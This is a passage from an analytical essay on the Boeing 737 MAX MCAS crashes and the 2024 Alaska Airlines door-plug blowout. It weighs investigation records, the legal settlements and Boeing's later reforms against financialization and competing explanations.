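The 737 MAX crashes left much better evidence about Boeing's design decisions than the 787's troubles did. Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators reconstructed the flights. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and its staff held two dozen formal interviews. Federal prosecutors obtained a statement of facts that Boeing agreed was true. These records leave little doubt about how the MCAS flight-control software contributed to the crashes, but why Boeing built it the way it did is harder to establish from them.

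### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), this made the nose rise during a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew at roughly 60 to 80 percent of the speed of sound. Airline pilots would not expect to fly this maneuver with passengers on board, but it is part of certification, and the FAA could have refused to approve an aircraft that handled badly in it. Boeing created MCAS to correct the problem.

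MCAS responded to the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The software worked in four steps:

1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack.
2. If the angle was too high, a flight computer moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
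3. The pilots could use electric switches to move the stabilizer back.
4. If the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

In a real wind-up turn, lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack and MCAS stops. A broken sensor may keep reporting a high angle whatever the aircraft does, in which case MCAS repeatedly pushes the nose down. Pilots could stop it by using two switches to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, which they could then adjust by hand.

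The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. If a sensor fails in this way on one flight in a million, software that relies on a single sensor will misfire that often. Software that acts only when both sensors agree will misfire on one flight in a trillion, provided the sensors fail independently. Real sensors can fail for a shared reason, such as a bad batch of parts, so the improvement would be smaller, but still large.

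### Three flights with a faulty sensor

Indonesia's accident investigators published their final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019, and Ethiopia's published an interim report on the second crash in March 2020. Accident investigators try to establish what happened to prevent another crash, and leave legal blame to others. The House committee relied on both reports for its account of the flights.

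The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of the aircraft. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. The captain left this step out of the maintenance log. The following morning, a new crew took off with the same sensor. MCAS activated more than 20 times before they lost control.

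Maintenance contributed to this crash. The mechanic supplied photographs as proof of the sensor work, but investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor after finding that it had not kept proper records or shown that it had adequate equipment and trained staff.

The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems. Its left sensor began to give false readings just after takeoff, and MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight.

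This fault is known to have triggered MCAS on three flights. Two crashed, and the crew that survived had help from a third pilot. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would recover, but they are strong evidence against assuming that recovery would be routine. Inexperience does not fully explain the crashes, because both Lion Air pilots and the Ethiopian captain had more than 4,000 hours each on 737s. But the Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on 737s, and the captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's 737 MAX simulator.

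The pilots also lacked an alert that Boeing was supposed to provide when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on more than 80 percent of 737 MAX aircraft, because the software made it depend on an optional display. Boeing missed the fault in a 2015 test and discovered it in August 2017. It then decided to wait until 2020 to fix the software, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines before the first crash. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

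It is uncertain whether the alert would have saved either flight. The FAA's acting head wrote that the aircraft did not need the alert to meet safety rules, although Boeing had to supply it once it was part of the approved design. The pilots would have learned from a working alert that a sensor was wrong, but not that the bad reading was moving the stabilizer. Neither crew's manuals covered MCAS, although Boeing described the software in a message to airlines in November 2018, between the two crashes.

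### How MCAS grew more powerful

In June 2015, Boeing employees told the FAA group responsible for setting training requirements that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was true at the time. On 30 March 2016, Keith Leverkuhn, the 737 MAX program's general manager, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign. It gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds, because the aircraft's behavior near a low-speed stall did not yet meet the certification rules.

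The software could now activate at speeds from about 20 to 80 percent of the speed of sound. That is nearly the aircraft's whole range of speeds, including those at takeoff and landing, when pilots have little height in which to recover. Boeing did not reassess the system or repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. This was probably its most serious technical mistake. Relying on one sensor may have looked tolerable when the software was meant for a rare maneuver, but it was much more dangerous once the software could push the nose down just after takeoff.

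Boeing's safety case also depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance, which an international team of regulators cited in its review of the 737 MAX's certification, assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, even a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". The test used the version of MCAS that Boeing had before it extended the software to low speeds. One slow response does not establish an average, but a safety assessment has to cover slower pilots as well as typical ones.

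The result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to.

Boeing engineers also raised relevant safety questions about MCAS. In December 2015, one of the employees with delegated authority asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS worked against the pilot's adjustments, an employee with that authority warned about false sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the danger. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague did not think it was, but said a pilot might "fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with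 the stabilizer badly out of position. The pilots on both fatal flights faced this situation.

Teal later told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom reported to him. If his account is accurate, nobody at the top of the program weighed the danger against the cost of avoiding it. That is closer to Rasmussen's theory of drift, in which people each know part of the risk, than to a deliberate choice to save money on safety.

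The finished software also broke Boeing's own design rules, which required that MCAS not interfere with the pilots' control or with recovery from a dive. Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, and neither had the FAA, as its acting head conceded to Congress in May 2019. The FAA would have scrutinized MCAS more closely if it had been classified that way.

### The goal of avoiding simulator training

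The best evidence that money affected MCAS concerns pilot training. The FAA ranks the training pilots need to switch between versions of an aircraft from Level A to Level E. Level B usually means a few hours on a computer or tablet. Level D usually means time in a full flight simulator. These simulators cost millions of dollars, and airlines also lose the pilots' working time. Teal described Level B training as a "design objective" of the 737 MAX. Requiring only Level B made the aircraft more attractive to airlines that already flew 737s and might otherwise switch to Airbus.

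In a December 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each 737 MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and $391 million on this customer alone. Prosecutors later used Boeing's estimate that simulator training would have cost it $243.6 million.

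The goal affected how Boeing described MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, employees planned to present it as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that adjusts the stabilizer. According to the minutes, if they emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An employee responsible for certification on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan, and the House committee found no evidence that this employee told the agency about it.

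On 30 March 2016, hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two events, and the settlement suggests it had not. In November 2016 the pilot found in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speed, and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that no one had told the two of them.

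By then the FAA had provisionally approved Level B training, believing that MCAS operated only in the wind-up turn. The two pilots did not correct this misunderstanding. A week after the exchange, and again in January 2017, Boeing asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report, saying it operated outside normal flight. The FAA published the report in July 2017 without mentioning MCAS.

The training goal changed what regulators and pilots knew about MCAS, but the evidence that it changed the software itself is much weaker. The committee's main findings on MCAS include no document in which anyone rejected a second sensor to save money or avoid training. The goal could still have changed the software indirectly, because employees who are trying to present a system as minor have a reason not to add warnings and safeguards that draw attention to it. There may never have been an official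 record of such reasoning.

The goal of cheap training is also limited evidence of shareholder influence. Southwest, a customer, wanted cheap training, and any manufacturer competing with Airbus would have wanted to offer it, so a privately owned Boeing could have signed the same contract.

### Rejected features, test hours and deadlines

Boeing turned down several features that might have helped the pilots. In 2013 an engineer proposed synthetic airspeed, a feature already on the 787, in which a computer estimates the aircraft's speed from other data to check its instruments. Managers refused because of the cost and because the feature might have led to simulator training. This is direct evidence that concerns about cost and training affected a safety decision. However, synthetic airspeed was separate from MCAS. It could have helped expose bad data, but the committee's findings don't establish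 that it would have kept MCAS from activating.

Boeing also obtained an exemption from a rule on crew alerts, so it did not have to install a system that ranks warnings to help pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that the system was impractical and expensive to add to the 737. Such a system might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits, but the exemption did not alter MCAS.

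Some critics also mention an MCAS indicator that Boeing considered in 2012 but never built as a separate light. It was meant to tell pilots when MCAS had failed to activate, but in the crashes MCAS did activate. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the pilots needed a display showing each time MCAS engaged and what it did to the stabilizer.

In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from regression testing of the 737 MAX's electronics, the repeat tests that check whether a change has broken something else. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of support for flight tests and 8,000 hours on an engineering simulator. These figures are evidence of pressure to save money on safety work, but they do not show which tests Boeing dropped or whether any of them would have exposed the weakness in MCAS. Boeing also made the cut four years before it redesigned MCAS, when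 the system was less dangerous.

Program leaders kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the first time workers powered on the aircraft and to its first flight. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator" but accepted that it also reminded employees of the schedule. The first flight was in January 2016, two months before the redesign, so the clock is a sign of how managers ran the program but not evidence that they rushed that decision.

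After the first flight, Boeing gave Teal a stock award for keeping to the schedule. This is the closest link in the investigation between stock-based pay and an individual engineer who made decisions about MCAS. It fits the concern Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled, that employers reward what they can easily measure, such as whether a deadline was met. But the award is not evidence that Teal would have acted differently without it, especially since he said he did not know the facts that made the redesign dangerous.

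A dispute about the 787 is better evidence that schedules affected safety approvals, although it did not involve MCAS. Boeing decided that some copper foil in the wings, which protected the fuel tanks from lightning, was unnecessary. It built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA had approved the change. In February 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing refused approval, but FAA managers reversed the decision a week later over the objections of their own specialists. One FAA employee complained that the agency was leaving a safety assessment to Boeing because the agency could not keep up with the delivery schedule.

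### What Boeing admitted in 2021

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer prosecution for three years and then drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing accepted responsibility for the actions of two of its technical pilots, who had begun deceiving the FAA's training group in November 2016. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The fine equaled the estimated saving on simulator training.

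The settlement contains evidence that Boeing's leaders did not organize the deception. The Department of Justice concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive, that it did not involve many employees, and that senior management did not facilitate it. Other Boeing employees had told the part of the FAA that judged whether the aircraft was safe to fly that MCAS could now operate at low speed. The FAA group that decided on training had separate staff and managers, and the information did not reach it.

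That conclusion is narrower than it appears, because prosecutors were investigating lies about training, not the quality of the design. They also negotiated the text with Boeing, and they gave the limited spread of the misconduct as a reason not to appoint an independent monitor. The chief technical pilot's lawyers denied that their client had misled regulators, as Deccan Herald reported, and a federal jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022. Victims' families objected that the agreed account was "limited" and offered a longer one in a court filing, *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, 2024).

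The House committee accused Boeing more broadly of a "culture of concealment". Its staff had examined far more than the training decision, including the faulty alert and the simulator test. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that the committee's Republicans called the report "partisan". The internal documents cited in the committee's report are stronger evidence than its description of Boeing's culture.

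The settlement also lists changes Boeing made after the deception. It created a permanent safety committee on its board, which had not had one before. It made all its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of business units, who are responsible for profits. It also brought together safety work that had been scattered across the company. Companies often reorganize after a disaster whether or not the old structure caused it, so these changes are only modest evidence that the earlier arrangement contributed to the crashes.

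### The criminal case after 2021

The Justice Department at first argued that the people killed were not legally victims of Boeing's crime. In October 2022, according to the department, a federal court in Texas held that they were. The applicable law defines a crime victim as someone "directly and proximately harmed" by the crime, so the order amounted to a finding that the lie about training had helped cause the deaths. Boeing pleaded not guilty in January 2023, although it had accepted the statement of facts two years earlier.

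The agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, the door plug blew off the Alaska Airlines aircraft (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing and the prosecutors proposed a guilty plea that July, but it never took effect.

In May 2025 Boeing and the Justice Department signed a different agreement, under which the department would not prosecute. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures, according to Fortune (2025). The department argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape further punishment (San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 families supported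 the deal, while others fought it. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he found the objecting families' arguments compelling but said he could not block the dismissal.

Thirty-one families appealed, and on 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against them (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). It held that prosecutors had consulted the families as the law required, and that it had no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). No jury has heard the evidence against Boeing, though prosecutors can bring the charge back if the company breaks the 2025 agreement.

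The Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS, a narrower explanation than the investigators gave. It did so in the background to a ruling about victims' rights, not after a trial on the causes. Better training would probably have improved the pilots' chances, but it would not have repaired the sensor or stopped MCAS from acting on a false reading.

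### How well the records support each link

The financialization explanation has the strongest evidence for its last link, from safety decisions to accidents. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, software that the pilots' manuals did not cover. Boeing contributed to both crashes, although poor maintenance also contributed to the Lion Air crash.

The evidence that budgets and schedules influenced safety decisions is strong for training and moderate for the design. Boeing's own documents connect cost and training with the plan to play down MCAS and the rejection of synthetic airspeed. No comparable document explains why Boeing kept a single sensor or skipped a new failure analysis after the redesign. Haste, cost and ordinary engineering error are all plausible reasons, and Teal's testimony points partly to poor communication.

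The investigation records provide only weak evidence that Boeing's shareholder-value goals shaped its budgets and schedules. They confirm that the company cut test hours and rewarded meeting deadlines. But the pressure they describe came most directly from competition with Airbus and from airlines that wanted cheap pilot training. Investors may have added to that pressure, for example by expecting higher profit margins, but the investigators did not compare Boeing's plans with what it would have done under other owners.

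The crash investigations add almost no evidence on the first link, that Boeing's leaders gave more weight to the share price after 1997. The evidence for that link still comes from what executives said, how the company paid them and how much cash it gave to shareholders.

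## What happened at Boeing after the 2024 door-plug blowout

Boeing's recovery since January 2024 is another test of the financialization explanation. If managing for the share price damaged safety, a change of priorities should repair it, though slowly, because a company cannot replace experienced workers or regain its employees' trust in a few months. After the Alaska Airlines accident of 5 January 2024, the FAA restricted Boeing's output and the company changed its chief executive.

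### How a 737 left the factory without four bolts

Four bolts keep a door plug from sliding upward off the twelve fittings that hold it against the fuselage frame. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the bolts were in place when the fuselage arrived at Boeing's Renton factory from its supplier, Spirit AeroSystems.

On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff found five damaged rivets next to the door plug. One of Spirit's suppliers had installed them, so Spirit's workers at Renton had to replace them. On 6 September a Spirit mechanic recorded the job as done, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over the rivets. The mechanic later blamed a mix-up with another aircraft. Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing disagreed. Meanwhile, the aircraft kept moving down the assembly line.

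To replace the rivets, workers had to open the plug, a job reserved for Boeing's door team. A note on 17 September reminded staff that any removal needed a removal record, which lists the steps for putting parts back and the inspections that must follow. Someone opened the plug the next morning, while the team member who usually did this work was on leave, and nobody created a record. Someone closed it on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph that employees exchanged that evening shows three of the four bolt positions empty and the fourth hidden.

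The next day an inspector signed off the rivet repair after checking the paperwork but not the aircraft. Interior panels already covered the door plug. Over the following months the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch, until it came off six minutes after a takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. None of the employees who gave statements said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

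### Records, training and oversight

Inspectors later found the bolts in place on all 169 other aircraft of the same type that they checked, so missing bolts were not a common fault. Boeing did, however, have frequent trouble with removal records. Its instruction on when to create one was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years. The instruction came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA between 2018 and 2023, and from 2019 employees filed dozens of internal reports about it. A review of Boeing's records found 62 earlier occasions when workers had opened or removed a door plug, all with the right paperwork, but such a review could not find unrecorded openings.

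New members of the door team learned by watching colleagues. Boeing had no list of tasks they had to master and kept no record of what they had practiced. Investigators interviewed five members of the team. Four had less than two years' experience with 737 doors, and none of those four had ever opened a door plug.

The shortage of experience extended well beyond the door team. A Boeing executive estimated that the share of workers with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to between 25 and 30 percent. Boeing had cut production and stopped hiring after the 737 MAX crashes, and then lost many older workers in the pandemic. In 2022 it hired quickly to return to its old production rate, and many of the recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The NTSB found that Boeing had not assessed the risks of this change.

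The FAA had five inspectors assigned to the 737 program. Its audits at Renton recorded 68 possible violations in the year to September 2023. None concerned the instruction on removals, although the FAA knew it had caused trouble for years. The FAA usually destroyed records of closed cases after five years, which made recurring problems harder to see. In the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), chair Jennifer Homendy said that the same weaknesses could just as easily have led to other defects and perhaps other accidents.

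The accident fits Rasmussen's theory of drift closely. Several safeguards had weakened separately, and nobody could see that they had all failed on one aircraft. The connection to shareholders is less direct. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, cited the FAA's poor surveillance as a contributing factor, and mentioned neither costs nor investors. If shareholder-value management caused the 737 MAX crashes, it also contributed to the door-plug accident, because the crashes were one reason Boeing lost experienced workers. The pandemic was another reason, and it would have affected Boeing under different owners too.

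Investigators could not establish whether production pressure contributed to the blowout. Several production workers mentioned pressure, but most considered it a normal part of meeting deadlines, and none said managers had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. One manager feared reprisals for reporting problems. The NTSB had designed a survey of Boeing's staff to get a broader picture, but a strike began two weeks before the launch date. By the time the strike ended, the agency judged that the answers would no longer reflect conditions at the factory in September 2023, so it dropped the survey.

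### What changed

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The FAA stops Boeing from raising 737 production above 38 a month |
| May 2024 | Boeing gives the FAA a safety and quality plan |
| August 2024 | Kelly Ortberg becomes chief executive |
| September to November 2024 | Machinists strike for seven weeks |
| October 2024 | Boeing announces job cuts of about 10 percent and raises about $24 billion by selling shares |
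| October 2025 | The FAA raises the 737 limit to 42 a month |
| December 2025 | Boeing completes its purchase of Spirit AeroSystems |

The safety and quality plan's six indicators measure how many employees are proficient at their jobs, how often suppliers run short, how many defects get past inspection, how much rework those defects cause, how many hours of rework each aircraft needs in final assembly, and how many jobs remain unfinished when it leaves the factory. Boeing had tracked such figures before, mainly to manage production. It revised them with the FAA so that a bad reading would trigger a safety review.

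This is a sensible response to Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of unmeasured work, but the indicators depend on staff recording their work honestly. The rivet repair on the Alaska Airlines aircraft would have counted as rework, while the missing bolts would not have appeared in any of the six figures, because nobody had recorded that the plug was open.

Other changes deal more directly with what went wrong. Staff must now assess the risk and plan for it before moving an aircraft to the next position with important work unfinished. New members of the door team must perform each task under supervision ten times. Boeing and Spirit also designed extra catches for the plug that must be engaged before workers can fit the interior panels. As of May 2025, Boeing expected to start installing them on new aircraft in 2026, once they were certified.

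Ortberg, an engineer who had run the aircraft-electronics company Rockwell Collins, chose to work from Seattle, although Boeing's official headquarters stayed in Virginia. Critics of the 2001 move to Chicago had long wanted something like this. Being near the factory may help, but Ed Pierson's experience in 2018 suggests that it does not guarantee that managers will act on warnings.

If Boeing had already owned Spirit in 2023, the two sides might have settled the argument about the rivets sooner. But Boeing's own staff were already responsible for opening the plug and recording its removal.

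With the share sale, Boeing took in money from shareholders instead of paying it out. The sale raised more than half of what Boeing had spent on buybacks between 2013 and 2019, and over 20 times what all its earlier public share issues had brought in. But Boeing had stopped paying ordinary shareholders well before the door-plug accident. It suspended buybacks in April 2019 and its dividend in March 2020, three and a half years before its workers left out the bolts.

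### Results by late 2026

Boeing built about 52 737s a month before 2018 and between 30 and 38 a month shortly before the accident. In 2026 it was trying to hold production steady at 47 a month, but a lag in wing supply delayed this (Airways, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX at 47 a Month*). Ortberg had been wary of going to 52 (CAPA, *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*), but Boeing later made that rate its goal for 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). An additional assembly line, the North Line, cleared a regulatory hurdle in November 2026, but Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

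The FAA also certified two long-delayed versions of the 737 MAX in 2026. It approved the smallest, the 737-7, in the third quarter, according to Boeing (2026), and the largest, the 737-10, on 20 October (OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026)). Boeing said the 737-10 went through nearly 1,000 test flights and has an improved angle-of-attack system. The improved system is relevant to the MCAS crashes, but certification covers an aircraft's design, and the door plug's design did not cause the 2024 blowout.

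Boeing's finances remained weak. In the third quarter of 2026 it had $464 million of free cash flow, but its airliner division made an operating loss of $697 million (Airways, *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash*). Its debt was $45.9 billion (24/7 Wall St., *Boeing Q3 2026*, 2026). The finance chief forecast free cash flow of $2 billion for the year (CAPA, *Boeing CFO forecasts USD2bn free cash flow for 2026*). At that rate Boeing would need about 23 years to pay off its debt, which leaves little room for buybacks.

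Airlines did not abandon Boeing, which reported a record order backlog of $745 billion, including more than 6,300 airliners. The threat of losing customers, which Klein and Leffler relied on, is weak here because the only other large supplier is Airbus, which has a long waiting list of its own. The backlog is therefore better evidence of demand for aircraft than of airlines' confidence in Boeing's factories.

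Evidence about employees is more limited. Their pride had partly recovered by 2026, according to Boeing's own surveys, but like the rise in morale after 2003, that is weak evidence about safety culture. The FAA provided more telling information in September 2025, when it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other violations, that a Boeing employee had pressured a colleague who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague believed did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. This supports the complaints in the 2016 survey, but it describes the company before the reforms. The proposed fine equals about 17 minutes of Boeing's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, too little to change the behavior of a profit-minded company.

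Outside observers have mostly praised Ortberg. Homendy said in June 2025 that he had made many safety improvements but that more remained to be done (OPB, 2025). A year later, *Como o novo CEO da Boeing tirou empresa da crise de acidentes* (Tully, 2026) credited him with operating discipline, a focus on engineering and a change of culture. This praise should be treated with some caution, because journalists also praised Stonecipher for restoring order in 2004. Homendy's assessment carries more weight because she chaired the NTSB, which had spent 17 months investigating the factory. The NTSB still wanted better evidence, and recommended that the FAA appoint an independent panel to review the safety culture of Boeing's airliner division.

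### Why the recovery is a weak test

Too much changed at once to credit any improvement in quality to Ortberg's new priorities. Regulation and workers' growing experience may explain it equally well. From January 2024 the FAA limited production, sent more inspectors and met Boeing's leaders weekly to review their progress. The limit left Boeing with less to gain from hurrying, whatever its managers thought of shareholders. Workers hired in 2022 also gained experience with each year they stayed, and would probably have made fewer mistakes under the old management too.

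Most of the available results measure output or money. A higher production rate could reflect better work, since well-trained staff spend less time on repairs, but it could equally reflect a return to old habits. Accidents are too rare to show which explanation is right. Suppose that before the reforms one 737 in every 1,000 left the factory with a defect as serious as the missing bolts. At 42 a month, Boeing builds about 1,000 aircraft in two years. Even if nothing had improved, there would be a 37 percent chance that none of them had such a defect (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

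Boeing had stopped shareholder payouts by 2020, but its factory procedures were still failing in 2023. The simplest version of the financialization explanation, in which payouts take money away from safety work, does not fit this timing well. Proponents can plausibly answer that habits and lost skills outlast the policy that caused them. But unless they say in advance how long the lag should be, no result could disprove their explanation. They could blame continued failures on the lingering effects of the old goals and take any improvement as proof that the new goals work.

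It is uncertain whether Boeing's priorities have changed, because it stopped its payouts when it ran short of cash. Investors are also still watching the company, and its share price fell sharply on 27 October 2026 after it gave a cautious outlook, according to Euronews' *Boeing shares tumble after it releases cautious growth forecast* (2026). In July, Ortberg said that Boeing should be able to afford a successor to the 737 MAX by the end of the decade, though demand might limit it more than money (The Irish Times' *Boeing says it will be ready to fund new plane programme* (2026)). In Aviation Week's *Why Boeing’s CEO Sees The Next Narrowbody 'Moving To The Right'*, he expected that aircraft to come later than previously thought. If Boeing spent its first large surplus on a new aircraft instead of resuming buybacks, that would be much stronger evidence of a change in goals than anything it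 has done while short of money.

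## Other explanations for the 737 MAX crashes

The 737 MAX program faced pressures besides those from shareholders. Airbus was taking Boeing's customers, aviation rules made small changes cheaper than new designs, and the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees to check much of the work. Critics and defenders of Boeing have used each of these facts to explain the crashes.

Another explanation for the crashes competes with financialization if a manufacturer whose owners cared little about the share price would have made the same mistakes in the same position. If the mistakes also depended on managers putting financial returns first, both explanations are needed.

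### Competition with Airbus

Defenders of the 2011 decision to put new engines on the 737, including Aboulafia, think it was the right response to the A320neo. If any manufacturer would have done the same, a company with less generous shareholder payouts should have made a similar choice, and Airbus had already done so by putting new engines on the A320.

But the 737 was less suited to new engines. The space under its wings was too small for the larger engine Boeing wanted, so Boeing flattened the bottom of the engine housing to gain an inch of clearance, according to Dollars & Sense. The engines' new position also led to MCAS.

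Those who attribute the crashes to financialization reply that Boeing's cost-saving plan for the 787 helped create the emergency of 2011. Hughes (2024), in *Comment*, cites the analyst Nick Cunningham, who suggests that the 787's overruns made Boeing dither over a successor to the 737.

Competition from Airbus explains Boeing's decision to put new engines on the 737 much better than it explains the design of MCAS. A 737 MAX whose software checked both angle-of-attack sensors would have competed with the A320neo just as well.

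### Rules that rewarded small changes

A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft can keep much of the old approval and concentrate on proving that the changes are safe. Pilots who fly the older version can move to the new one after a short course if regulators consider the two similar enough. *Boeing 737 MAX* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) lists simpler approval, a faster launch and less pilot training as advantages of redesigning the 737.

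If these rules were the main cause, Boeing would have resisted any change that threatened the similarity between versions, even an affordable one. Its rejection of synthetic airspeed and its plan to play down MCAS both fit this prediction well. A state-owned manufacturer selling to the same airlines would have had the same reasons to do both.

Proponents of the shareholder-value explanation can answer that the rules made changes expensive but still allowed them. The cost to Boeing was at least $1 million per aircraft for Southwest, which a company less concerned with its margins might have accepted. The rules also did not stop Boeing from connecting MCAS to the second sensor.

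### A weakened regulator

Managers everywhere try to cut costs and hurry products to market, so ProMarket argues that the more interesting question about Boeing is "who let it happen".

A 2005 FAA change to delegated certification partly explains the crashes. Manufacturers began to choose and supervise the employees who did safety approvals, and those employees took their concerns to company managers instead of the FAA, according to DSHR's Blog's *737 MAX* (2019), which draws on reporting by the journalist Alec MacGillis. Boeing engineers working on the FAA's behalf wrote the safety analysis of MCAS. Regulators in Europe, Canada and elsewhere received the same document, as Gates, Miletich and colleagues reported in The Seattle Times, so a mistake by Boeing could pass through several countries' checks.

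The FAA also responded weakly to its own warning. A month after the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that the 737 MAX could have a fatal crash every two or three years if nobody changed the design. The agency let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came within four months.

If weak regulation was the main cause of the crashes, strict supervision should prevent such failures whatever a company's goals are, and other manufacturers under the same system should have similar failures. The 787's battery flaw is consistent with the first prediction, since the FAA missed that flaw too. But the FAA's failure to catch these flaws does not explain how they arose, and Boeing employees kept the FAA's training group from learning what MCAS could do.

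Proponents add that Boeing helped weaken the regulator, because its lobbyists began pushing for the new system in 2003. Critics also point to Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, left for the manufacturers' trade association in 2013 and returned in July 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. His career is weak evidence about MCAS, since he was outside the FAA when Boeing redesigned the software and when the agency certified the aircraft. Lobbying also isn't limited to shareholder-minded companies, since a family-owned manufacturer would prefer lighter regulation too.

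### Engineering error

Boeing's engineers may simply have made a mistake. They expected pilots to recognize a fault within seconds, and they divided the work in a way that left the people who approved the redesign unaware of how the whole system could fail.

Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, called MCAS a fatally flawed design. He argued that its failure did not look like the standard stabilizer fault pilots learn to handle. The columnist who discussed the dispute in Flying agreed and added that nobody can reliably predict how people will react to several cockpit emergencies at once.

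If ordinary error is enough to explain the crashes, investigators should find no evidence that anyone traded the safety of MCAS for money. So far they have found no document in which someone rejected a second sensor because of its cost. Similar mistakes should also have occurred at Boeing before it began managing for shareholder value, and at least one did, in the 737's rudder.

Proponents accept that engineers make mistakes but argue that a healthy safety culture catches them. The Bloomberg journalists Peter Robison and Julie Johnsson, quoted on DSHR's Blog, reported that pilots had worked closely with engineers on the 777. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was trying to make customer training profitable, and a dispute over outside contractors was distracting many of its pilots.

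A financial goal could plausibly lead to a misjudgment about pilots in this way. But Boeing already had a warning from the 2012 simulator test, and its engineers needed to act on that result more than they needed further advice from pilots.

### Airlines and pilots

The journalist and pilot William Langewiesche put much of the blame on the crews. In a September 2019 article for The New York Times Magazine, he called the crashes "a textbook failure of airmanship" (quoted in The Independent). He argued that the pilots failed to recognize a variant of a simple fault and flew too fast at low altitude.

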